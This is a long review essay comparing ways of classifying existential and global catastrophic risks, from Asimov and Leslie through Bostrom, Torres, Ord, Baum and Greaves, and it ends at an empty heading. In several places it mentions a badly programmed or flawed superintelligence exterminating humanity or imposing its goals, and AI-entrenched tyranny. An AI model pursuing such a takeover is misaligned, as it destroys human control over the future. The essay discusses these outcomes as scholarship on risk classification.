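# Typologies of existential and global catastrophic risk, and how well they fit AI scenarios

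## Terms and purposes of classifying catastrophes

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Common examples include pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these might kill everyone or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, and researchers call those existential risks. Writers have tried to sort such disasters into categories since the late 1970s, and they still disagree about which categories to use.

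### Global, existential, extinct

The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population and about a tenth of all people then alive. It was still a regional disaster that never reached the Americas, and European society survived it. The term "global catastrophe" has no precise minimum, so whether the Black Death qualifies depends on whether one goes by the number of deaths or by geographic spread.

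A large nuclear war would meet any such threshold, but if some hundreds of millions of people survived and their descendants rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe and not an existential one. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, from which humanity as a whole would recover, but included an all-out war between the largest nuclear powers, because the survivors might not recover. Earlier generations may already have used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores that a second industrial civilisation would need.

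Whether a tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe depends more on its permanence than on its cruelty. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as a horrible disaster that humanity could endure. A world tyranny whose surveillance could defeat every future rebellion is an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people go on living under it.

Human extinction means the death of every living human. A clear example is an asteroid impact that kills everyone, which Bostrom estimated would require an asteroid more than one kilometre across, and probably three to ten.

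The argument for defining existential catastrophes by permanence rather than by the number of deaths comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Not everyone gives that much weight to people who do not exist yet. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, cites the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about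 making happy people". Readers who agree with Narveson have less reason to treat existential risks as a separate class.

Even people who accept the category disagree about its boundaries. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*. If people changed themselves so much that biologists would no longer assign them to that species, he would not call it extinction, and he thinks it might be very desirable. A world of machine successors could therefore count as the end of humanity under a biological definition but as its continuation under his.

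In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and surveys rival definitions. These differ on whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. If a collapse cut humanity's chance of a good future from 80 per cent to 5 per cent, but the survivors got lucky and reached a good future anyway, the collapse would be an existential catastrophe judged by prospects but not by results.

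### Hazards, scenarios and outcomes

A hazard is the process or event that could do the damage, such as an asteroid, a pathogen or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend). A scenario describes a sequence of events from a starting point to an outcome, which is the condition humanity ends up in.

People often use "nuclear war" to mean a hazard, a scenario and an outcome all at once. Beard and Torres describe a scenario typical of scientists' warnings, in which a nuclear conflict starts firestorms, the firestorms send soot into the stratosphere, and famine follows. The same hazard could lead to other scenarios, including one in which both sides stop after a few warheads. The famine could also have different outcomes, since survivors might rebuild, never regain an industrial society, or die out. Someone who classifies by hazard will therefore file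 the same case differently from someone who classifies by outcome. Bostrom met this difficulty with AI in 2002, when he classified risks by outcome. He listed badly programmed superintelligence under two of his four classes because it might exterminate humanity or might take over and impose its faulty goals on the future.

Whether something counts as a risk also depends on what people know. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but nobody was certain of that beforehand, so Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk. Any catalogue of catastrophes includes some entries because of similar uncertainty, and better physics or biology may one day remove them.

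Hazards do no harm where there is nothing for them to reach. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, bring into the subject a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people or systems easier to damage. Exposure covers the people, assets or systems that the hazard can reach. If a volcanic eruption fills the upper air with sunlight-blocking particles, the particles are the hazard, and the exposure is everyone whose food grows under the dimmed sky. Thin grain reserves are a vulnerability, as are governments that ban food exports at the first sign of shortage. Because risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, it falls to zero if any one of them does, and halving one halves the risk. The formula shows why a government that cannot stop a volcano can still lower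 the risk from one, but it can't be used for calculation because nobody has a unit for the vulnerability of a civilisation.

### What a typology has to do

A typology divides cases into categories along one or more chosen dimensions, so that each category has a rule for what belongs in it. A plain list only names things. Typologies are also commonly called "schemes" or "classifications."

Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, part of a running literature review on societal collapse, describes both a list and a typology. Sepasspour (2023) drew the list from 31 books and 7 reports. It contains the eight risks that came up most often: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. An engineered virus belongs under both biotechnology and pandemics, an overlap that matters only when counting, because the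 virus could be counted twice. For the typology, Tähtinen and colleagues (2024) collected 153 possible crises from 1,714 documents and 54 interviews with experts, then divided them by the part of society or nature in which each arises: political, economic, social-cultural-health, technological, legal or environmental. Uncontrolled AI goes under technological crises, in the same subgroup as the militarisation of space.

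One can judge a typology by four standards:

1. Exclusivity: the categories do not overlap, so each case has one place.
2. Completeness: every case has a place.
3. Consistency: different people, given the same case, put it in the same category.
4. Usefulness: the sorting helps someone decide something.

It is easy to make a classification scheme exclusive and complete, but harder to make it useful as well. For example, the categories "AI" and "not AI" are exclusive and complete, but readers learn nothing from them.

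The usual way to make a classification complete is to add a category for unforeseen risks. Bostrom put one in each of his four classes, reasonably arguing that it would be foolish to think we have foreseen everything. But no agency can plan for "something unforeseen" beyond keeping general reserves. Making categories mutually exclusive has a drawback too. Listing an engineered virus only under biotechnology keeps the categories distinct but removes it from the list that a health ministry reads.

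Consistency can also conflict with usefulness. Classifiers who sorted disasters by death toll would agree closely once they agreed on the numbers. But they would place Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of people next to his war that kills everyone, which would hide the difference he thought mattered most. Sorting by lost potential shows that difference, but classifiers with different ideas of a good future may disagree about what counts as a loss.

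Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, reached a similar view about the far more ordinary hazards that public agencies rank. An agency needs a manageable number of categories, and choosing them involves value judgments that can change the resulting ranking. Morgan, Florig and colleagues thought it could be useful to repeat the ranking with different categories, but doubted that agencies would have the resources or patience.

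### What people use typologies for

One use of classification is to find neglected risks. According to Existential Crunch's summary, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the United Nations' digital library for a set of existential threats. Nuclear war made up 69 per cent of the explicit mentions of existential risk, while AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes got very little attention or none. Boyd and Wilson could see these gaps only because they had categories to search for. Classification can also expose neglected outcomes. Bostrom observed in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction, and he proposed his classes partly to draw attention to other kinds of existential catastrophe.

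Boyd and Wilson also used classification to assign responsibility. They proposed a dedicated UN body for each major existential threat, with another above them to coordinate. Under such a plan, the categories determine which body is responsible for which threat, so a threat that falls between two categories may not be assigned to any body.

A third use is estimating probabilities, which has the strictest requirements. Bostrom described a direct method, which is to list the ways humanity could fail, give each a probability, and subtract the sum from one.

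P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The subtraction is correct only if the list includes every possible failure and no two of them can both happen. A missing category makes the future look safer than it is, and an overlap makes it look more dangerous. If two independent risks each have a 10 per cent chance, the sum is 20 per cent, while the chance that at least one occurs is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so the error is small. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the sum is an impossible 120 per cent, and the correct figure is 84 per cent.

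In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie assessed many separate dangers but declined to combine them, because a total risk cannot exceed 100 per cent. He was still inclined to put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps as high as 70 per cent. In his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell objected that actuaries combine several risks of death all the time. He was right that risks can be combined, but actuaries have mortality tables to work from. The dangers on Leslie's list are also not independent, since a world war would raise the chance of biological attack. Bostrom did not calculate a total from the individual risks either. He ranked them roughly within each class and gave a subjective estimate of at least 25 per cent for the total risk.

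People also use typologies to choose interventions. Beard and Torres describe how early researchers grouped risks by their main cause, traced the links from cause to catastrophe, and looked for a link to break. This works well for an asteroid, since there is only one causal chain and a rocket might break it. Beard and Torres doubt it works where many chains lead to the same disaster.

### From Asimov's classes to the schemes of the 2000s

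In the decades after 1945, scientists mostly warned about one danger at a time, such as fallout, pesticides or population growth. Isaac Asimov, a biochemist better known for his science fiction, covered the whole range in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which Beard and Torres call the first non-fiction book on the subject.

Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) sorts catastrophes into a typology with one dimension, the scale of destruction. According to the Kirkus Reviews review, catastrophes of the first class make the whole universe unfit for life, those of the second strike the solar system, and those of the third strike the Earth. The fourth class would end the human race, and the fifth would wipe out civilisation but leave a few survivors. The book's proportions look odd now. According to the table of contents in Barnes & Noble's listing, eleven of the fifteen chapters cover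 the first three classes, though Asimov placed the most likely catastrophes in those classes thousands to billions of years away. Computers get a heading in the last chapter, "The Dangers of Victory", among the threats to civilisation.

Asimov had trouble classifying war. Kirkus Reviews lists thermonuclear war in the fourth class and plain "war" among the routes to the fifth, which is understandable because the number of people a war kills depends on how it goes. The five classes also have no place for a permanent world tyranny, which need not destroy anything on Asimov's scale.

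Leslie's catalogue, published seventeen years later and reprinted in Times Higher Education, is closer to a list with headings. It lists seven risks as "already well recognised", including nuclear war, the greenhouse effect and disease. It divides the risks that people often fail to recognise into seven natural disasters and nine man-made ones, and each group ends with an entry called "Something-we-know-not-what". "Disasters connected with computers" is one entry in the man-made group. The final group covers risks from philosophy, such as Schopenhauer's view that it would be better not to exist.

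Leslie changed the basis of classification twice, from how well known a risk is, to whether people cause it, to whether it starts from an idea. As a result, the man-made group leaves out nuclear war, because everyone had heard of it, but includes annihilation by extraterrestrials. The heading "often unrecognised" was also bound to go out of date, but it was sensible for a book meant to alert readers to dangers they had overlooked.

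Bostrom recommended Leslie's book for more detail on several of the dangers he listed. His 2002 paper, from which Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field, kept many of the book's hazards but grouped them by what would be left of humanity's potential afterwards. This gave permanent tyranny a category, which earlier classifications had not done. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, went back to grouping hazards by cause.

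## Sorting by outcome

Classifying catastrophes by outcome means grouping them by what humanity would permanently lose, regardless of the cause. The best argument for this approach is that societies can't learn from existential catastrophes the way they learn from other disasters. They learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by suffering them and then changing the rules, but as Bostrom pointed out in 2002, an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. A scheme based on causes would group influenza with a plague that kills everyone, since both are diseases, even though watching an outbreak, limiting the damage and doing better next time is a sensible policy only for influenza.

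Permanent losses share other features, whether the cause is an asteroid or a tyrant. Preventing one is a global public good because everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing, so markets tend to supply too little prevention. The harm also falls on all later generations, although how much this adds to the value of prevention depends on how heavily one discounts future benefits.

A typology based on outcomes may also stay useful longer than a list of causes. In 2002 Bostrom thought the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was the most likely cause of sudden extinction, but nanotechnology is not among the eight risks that came up most often in Sepasspour's 2023 count. Sudden extinction could remain a category even as opinions about its most likely cause changed.

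Bostrom also uses outcome classes to choose between actions. His rule, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasts it with the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Because no action completely rules out extinction, people following that rule would act as if extinction were certain and simply enjoy the time they had left. People can apply Maxipok only if the classification lets them tell which outcomes are okay.

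### Scope against intensity

Bostrom's 2002 paper starts from three measures of a risk's size. Scope is how many people are at risk, intensity is how badly each of them would suffer, and probability is the best current subjective estimate that it will happen. Setting probability aside, he crossed three levels of scope with two of intensity to get six kinds of risk, with these examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
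|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

"Terminal" covers more than death. For one person it includes a life sentence in prison or permanent, severe brain damage, and for a people it includes permanent enslavement. Bostrom defines an existential risk as the risk of a terminal outcome for everyone. The prisoner analogy is helpful but imperfect, because a prisoner remembers freedom, whereas most people under a permanent world tyranny would be born into it.

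Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 collection expands the 2002 grid, adding a "transgenerational" level above the global one and an "imperceptible" column beside the endurable one. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) suspects that ageing prompted the extra level. Ageing kills everybody, so it counts as global and terminal on the 2002 grid, even though the human lineage continues. The 2008 grid still has a question mark in the box for ageing.

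The philosopher Torres does not dispute the values behind the grid but thinks it is badly constructed. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe extent in space, while "transgenerational" describes extent in time. The scale therefore has no place for a harm that affects one person and then passes down a family, such as a survivable mutation in the cells that produce eggs or sperm. The grid also counts some survivable events as terminal, because its definition of "terminal" includes a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. "Imperceptible" is a mild form of "endurable", so it should not have its own column.

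Torres's replacement has three dimensions: intensity (endurable or terminal), extent in space (personal, local or global) and extent in time (generational or transgenerational). That makes twelve combinations. Ageing is classed as global, terminal and generational. The eruption of the Toba supervolcano, whose volcanic winter lasted six to ten years, is classed as global, endurable and generational, and a permanent world tyranny as global, endurable and transgenerational.

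Bostrom's 2013 paper had already dealt with one of these complaints by replacing "terminal" with "crushing", which can describe a life as well as a death. It also separates harms that last for many generations (trans-generational) from those that affect all or nearly all future generations (pan-generational). Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. The paper still puts space and time on the same scale. Bostrom could reply that the scale only has to single out existential risks, which it does, and that the misplaced mutation is a problem for people who study smaller risks.

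Torres's version is tidier, but existential risks no longer fit in one category. They include every global, terminal, transgenerational risk, plus any endurable ones that someone judges bad enough. Torres calls both kinds existential because humanity could neither recover from them nor learn from them.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The grid separates existential risks from all others. Bostrom divided existential risks further into four classes, based on whether humanity survives and whether it reaches "posthumanity", a stage at which people or their successors have far greater capacities than humans have today.

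A bang is the extinction of intelligent life from Earth in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose. Bostrom ranked eleven of them roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a basis for discussion:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
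5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as a particle-accelerator experiment that destroys the planet
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

The entries within the class are causes, so the scheme still sorts by cause, but one level down. It also distinguishes accidents from deliberate misuse. Nanotechnology appears twice because Bostrom thought careful engineers could make accidents very unlikely, for example by building machines that cannot copy themselves, whereas a malicious user would leave out such safeguards. He admitted that military use might blur the distinction, as it has with nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert.

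Bostrom ranked the catch-all entry above disease and asteroids, so he thought an unknown danger was more likely to end humanity than several familiar ones. He left out supernovae, supervolcanoes, the gradual loss of human fertility and other risks because he considered them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. Exhausted resources or ruined ecosystems could cause one, especially if another disaster had already destroyed the technology people would need to cope. A world government, perhaps inspired by religion or ecology, could halt progress and use surveillance to prevent revolt. The technical obstacles to posthumanity might also prove too great. Bostrom also listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning a long-run decline in intellectual ability if less able people had more children. He largely dismissed these because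 IQ scores had been rising and human evolution is too slow to matter before other changes overtake it. He considered crunches much less probable than bangs.

A shriek is a posthuman future that realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In one of Bostrom's examples, an upload (a human mind running on a computer) repeatedly uses its growing intelligence to improve itself, until it is so far more capable than everyone else that the future comes to reflect its selfish preferences. A flawed superintelligence or a repressive world government could produce a similar result. Bostrom gave shrieks substantial probability.

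A whimper is a slower outcome in which a posthuman civilisation arises, then drifts irreversibly to a state where the things people value have disappeared or survive only in tiny amounts. Bostrom named two whimpers he thought significant: conquest by hostile aliens and an evolutionary process that he set out in eleven steps. In the evolutionary process, uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be fast. Some would spend part of their resources on art, play or friendship, which Bostrom calls hobbies, while others would spend everything on growth.

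If property rights held perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had but own a shrinking share of total wealth. Without such protection, they would die out. A society could tax the non-hobbyists to even things up, but it would then lose ground to societies that did not. Bostrom concludes that the only escape may be a single highest authority, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He calls the argument a suggestive narrative, not a proof.

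Superintelligence is both a bang and a shriek. A world government also falls into two classes, since it is a crunch if it stops humanity from reaching posthumanity and a shriek if it takes control afterwards.

Bostrom defines a bang as the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life", but read literally, this definition excludes one of his own examples. In the example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The superintelligence would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so by that definition intelligent life would have survived.

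### What changed in 2013

Bostrom's 2013 classes replace posthumanity with "technological maturity". *Democratising Risk*, a critique by Cremer and Kemp (2024) that first circulated in 2021, gives his meaning as the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". The new classes depend first on whether humanity reaches maturity. If it does not, they distinguish extinction from survival. If it does, they distinguish a result that was flawed from the beginning from one that was spoiled later.

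| 2002 | Nearest class in 2013 | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | It can be slow, but must come before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | It has three forms: unrecovered collapse, recurrent collapse and a plateau |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is bad beyond repair |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination, or flawed realisation | The class depends on whether decline was inevitable from the start |

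The match is loosest for whimpers. Flawed realisation includes civilisations that reach maturity in a way that dooms them to decline after flourishing briefly. The evolutionary whimper fits there if competition was already under way when humanity matured. Conquest by aliens counts as subsequent ruination because it might strike a civilisation with excellent prospects.

The 2013 revision covers a case that the 2002 scheme left out, in which human fertility declines over several centuries until nobody is left. The decline is too slow to be a bang, and it is not a crunch, because human life does not continue. The other two classes require posthumanity. The new scheme counts it as human extinction. The revision also stopped classifying catastrophes by their speed. Bostrom had called an alien conquest a whimper because a civilisation spread across galaxies would take a long time to destroy. By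 that reasoning, the same aliens would cause a bang if they attacked while humanity still lived on one planet, and a whimper if they waited until it had spread. The 2013 scheme also puts the two attacks in different classes, but for the better reason that humanity would have achieved more by the time of the later one.

The questions also make the scheme complete, because every future either includes technological maturity or does not. But somebody still has to judge when a mature civilisation is flawed, just as somebody had to judge when a posthuman one was undesirable.

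### Ord's tree

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorted existential catastrophes by the kind of future they would leave humanity stuck in. Extinction is a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse is a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". These classes are easier to explain than Bostrom's because they do not mention posthumanity or technological maturity. They also keep all human extinctions together, whereas Bostrom's 2013 scheme divides them by whether humanity had already reached technological maturity.

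Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the three kinds and gives examples of its own:

- **Undesired dystopias**, which nobody wants. The article borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but no individual can safely stop obeying.
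- **Enforced dystopias**, which some people want and impose on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- **Desired dystopias**, which most inhabitants want. In an example from Bostrom, people hand over more and more activity to uploads or AI agents that turn out not to be conscious, and eventually nobody is left who can experience anything. The society looks busy and advanced, and its members may insist that their lives are worth living.

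Dividing dystopias into enforced, undesired and desired is useful because each kind calls for a different remedy. A resistance movement might end an enforced dystopia. It would have nobody to overthrow in an undesired one, where the inhabitants need a way to change their behaviour together. In a desired dystopia, people would first have to learn that something was wrong.

Ord's classes only partly match Bostrom's. Ord's extinction corresponds to Bostrom's human extinction, and collapse to one form of stagnation, but a dystopia could be either stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on its technology. Bostrom would class a world that stays at roughly today's level of technology for ever as a plateau, and therefore an existential catastrophe, while Ord would count it as one only if the world were also terrible or nearly worthless.

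### Trajectories instead of end states

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), classify the whole path that civilisation takes and not only where it ends. They imagine a graph with time along the bottom and some measure of civilisation, such as population or welfare, up the side. They distinguish four kinds of path:

- **Status quo**: civilisation stays broadly as it is.
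- **Catastrophe**: one or more events do it significant harm.
- **Technological transformation**: radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
- **Astronomical**: it expands beyond Earth.

Two of these may be good, so this is a classification of futures in general, with catastrophe as one branch. Its main advantage is that it can represent a path that goes down and comes back up. If a nuclear war were followed by ten thousand years of farming and then full recovery, a scheme of end states would not class it as an existential catastrophe and would leave out the ten thousand years. A graph of the path would include them.

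Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the classes overlap. A technological breakthrough might lead to catastrophe or to the settlement of space, which puts one future in two classes. The boundaries are also loose. The status quo class covers United Nations projections ranging from about 9.5 billion to 13.5 billion people in 2100, and Baum and colleagues call its exact limits "fuzzy and debatable". The definition of "catastrophe" also varies. In their paper it means significant harm to civilisation, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, a summary for general readers, describes catastrophe trajectories as those in which civilisation collapses. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity but left governments intact would meet the paper's definition but not the summary's.

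Baum and colleagues deliberately leave the vertical axis unlabelled because people with different values would plot different quantities, such as total welfare, average welfare, or, for those who care most about the worst off, a measure of inequality. As a result, they can describe an indefinite status quo without calling it a disaster, which Bostrom cannot. They think the status quo is unlikely to last, since even if nothing else intervenes, the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years.

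### Astronomical suffering as an outcome of its own

All the schemes above that measure loss have trouble with outcomes worse than extinction. The EA Forum defines a dystopia as a civilisation that lacks most of the value it could have had. A classical utilitarian might apply that word to a world in which everyone for ever lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because a world designed for positive experience could be so much better. A world of unending torture would fall into the same class, even though almost anyone would prefer extinction to it and hardly anyone would prefer extinction to the prosperous world.

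Some researchers therefore treat suffering on an astronomical scale as a separate outcome. Kaj Sotala, one of Baum's co-authors, and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 for a category of "suffering risks", or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering far exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history. The category matters most to people who think preventing suffering is more important than creating happiness. Baum and colleagues note that, on such views, the survival and growth of the human population could be bad if it greatly increased suffering. In that case, reducing the risk of extinction might raise the risk of a worse outcome.

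Permanence is a poor criterion for classifying outcomes that involve extreme suffering. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an enormous number of tormented people this century. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life is back to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could be as great as in human extinction, yet humanity's prospects after 2200 would be intact. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and sees some merit in a definition that excludes it, because the cases that worry people in practice all involve lasting losses. Someone whose main concern is suffering has less reason to accept that exclusion.

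Suffering works better as a separate dimension than as another class alongside extinction, collapse and dystopia. A dystopia may contain vast suffering or, like the society of unconscious machines, none. A civilisation that flourishes by most measures could also cause great suffering to others. Baum and colleagues point out that people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and that the total value of the present world may be negative if animals count. Measuring suffering separately lets a typology record both the flourishing and the suffering, which a single set of exclusive classes would not allow.

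### The dispute over humanity's potential

To judge that humanity has lost its potential, we need some idea of what that potential was. Bostrom accepted this in 2002 when he wrote that shrieks cannot be identified without knowing what is desirable. He gave the example that many people now alive would like to live long enough to become posthuman. He left open whether "desirable" includes their wish, but if it does, a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, since nearly all of them would be dead by then.

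Cremer and Kemp go much further, arguing that the usual definitions come from what they call the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living; total utilitarianism, on which the best world has the largest sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, on which an action's effects on the far future can outweigh its effects on people now alive. They regard this combination as rare, and cite a survey of philosophers in which 23.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs.

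Their best example is a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, this counts as permanent stagnation and is therefore an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Most people would probably find that strange. Bostrom can answer that outcomes in the same class need not be equally bad, just as theft and murder are both crimes but not equally serious. That is a fair answer, but the class is meant to mark the outcomes that humanity should avoid above all others, and many people would be delighted with such a future.

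A second answer is that Bostrom at least states his values openly. Cremer and Kemp concede this, and find an explicit commitment to technological maturity easier to reject than a vaguer definition with the same commitment left unstated. Bostrom's 2013 paper also argues that, since current ideas about value may be mistaken, humanity should preserve its ability to discover better ones and act on them. On that reading, technological maturity is desirable because it leaves more choices open, including the choice to live simply.

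Ord defines an existential catastrophe more abstractly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and does not specify that potential in advance. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is backwards, because people cannot protect their potential before they know what it is. They also ask why a permanent return to life without agriculture should count as a catastrophe for someone who values freedom, virtue or equality more than technology.

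Ord could reply that some losses close off choices on almost any view. An industrial society could decide to give up farming, but a few scattered bands of foragers could not decide to build hospitals. Cremer and Kemp partly accept this, granting that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would eliminate many plausibly good futures. They have doubts about cases where keeping one future open closes another, such as the pace of technological progress, which a transhumanist sees danger in slowing and others see danger in speeding up.

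The desired dystopia is the hardest of these for Ord to defend. Its inhabitants want the world they have, so he cannot appeal to their wishes. He has to say that they are mistaken, which requires a view about value that they do not share. Most people would probably accept that verdict if the inhabitants were not conscious, but far fewer would if they were contented believers in a religion that forbids space travel.

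Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions leave out the numbers. A loss of potential must be "drastic", but nobody has said how drastic. Greaves offers a way to make this exact, with a threshold that she calls α. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if

loss of expected value > α × (expected value of humanity's future)

where the expected value of humanity's future is what would disappear if everyone died immediately and painlessly. She thinks 90 per cent a possible value for α and 50 per cent also reasonable. Suppose that a good future has an 80 per cent chance, that a war reduces this to 30 per cent, and that all other futures are worth nothing. The loss is 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, so the war is an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold and not at the higher one. Greaves does not mind the vagueness, because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way. It is a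 real handicap for anyone who wants two analysts to classify the same event alike.

Cremer and Kemp would rather have scientists study the causes of global catastrophes and human extinction, while philosophers separately debate how bad extinction would be and which forms of society are good. Researchers could then study extinction much more easily without agreeing on values. But a world tyranny in which nobody died would have no obvious place on the scientific side, and including such outcomes was one of the main reasons for classifying by lost potential. The two sides are closer on the clear cases than the tone of the dispute suggests. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and in 2002 Bostrom similarly described his shrieks as bad under "most reasonable interpretations" of what is desirable.

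### How anyone could know that a loss is permanent

Even people who agree on values would have to classify a collapse or a dystopia without knowing whether it is permanent, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards.

Greaves shows that permanence is hard to build into a definition, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. One possible definition treats humanity's potential as the best future still possible, and a catastrophe as an event that makes that future impossible. She imagines a world dictatorship that is secure except for a 1 per cent chance that someone will eventually overthrow it. The definition plainly gives the wrong answer here, that no catastrophe has occurred, because the best future is still possible.

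In a note, Ord also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this too, because dictatorships are disastrous for the very reason that nobody expects humanity to act that way. She prefers to measure potential by expected value. The 1 per cent chance is then weighted at only 1 per cent, so the dictatorship qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

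However, probabilities depend on evidence, and people have different evidence. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used advanced AI to make itself impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still rationally hopes for a successful revolt. She thinks the catastrophe happened when the regime took power rather than when the public found out, and she adjusts her definition to give that result. The adjusted definition does not help the public recognise the catastrophe.

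Whether a collapse is permanent depends partly on what happens to the survivors. Maher and Baum (2013) observed in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* that most research had dealt with preventing catastrophes instead. Baum and colleagues later gathered the available evidence on survivors. Estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from 150 to 40,000. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have founded the original populations of the Americas and Polynesia, but they arrived in places with plenty of food, which survivors of a global catastrophe might not have. A small group could also last for many generations before a disease or a feud wiped it out.

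Baum and colleagues think survivors would probably recover farming, because they would have libraries, surviving crops and the memory that farming works. If they did not recover it soon, they might have to wait for the right climate. Humans have had roughly their present mental abilities through three warm periods between ice ages, but developed agriculture in only one. These periods occur roughly every 100,000 years, so a collapse could seem permanent for longer than civilisation has existed and still prove temporary. Industry's recovery is less certain, because industry developed independently only once, in Britain, and the cheapest fossil fuels are gone. If industry were lost, Baum and colleagues tentatively give recovery and non-recovery comparable chances, but they stress that there are too few historical cases to support reliable conclusions.

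There is even less evidence about dystopias, since no regime has ever ruled the whole world. Simple arithmetic suggests that permanence would be hard to achieve. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling in each decade has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years (0.99¹⁰⁰), but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting ten thousand (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). To last indefinitely, a regime would need its chance of falling to keep shrinking towards zero. Bostrom thought that advanced surveillance or mind control might achieve this. If he is right, whether a long tyranny becomes an existential catastrophe depends on how well its technology keeps working after its founders have died.

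## Sorting by cause

Classifying catastrophes by cause means grouping them by where the hazard comes from. Some causes can be measured in advance. Astronomers can count dangerous asteroids now, whereas nobody can tell whether a collapse is permanent until long afterwards. The best argument for sorting by cause is that established disciplines already study most of the causes. Bostrom and Ćirković, editing *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), could ask a geologist to write about supervolcanoes, a physicist about particle accelerators and an economist about totalitarian government. Outcome categories such as "shrieks" and "whimpers" don't correspond to academic disciplines in this way. Sorting by cause remains common, and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, goes through the subject cause by cause.

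### What a track record can support

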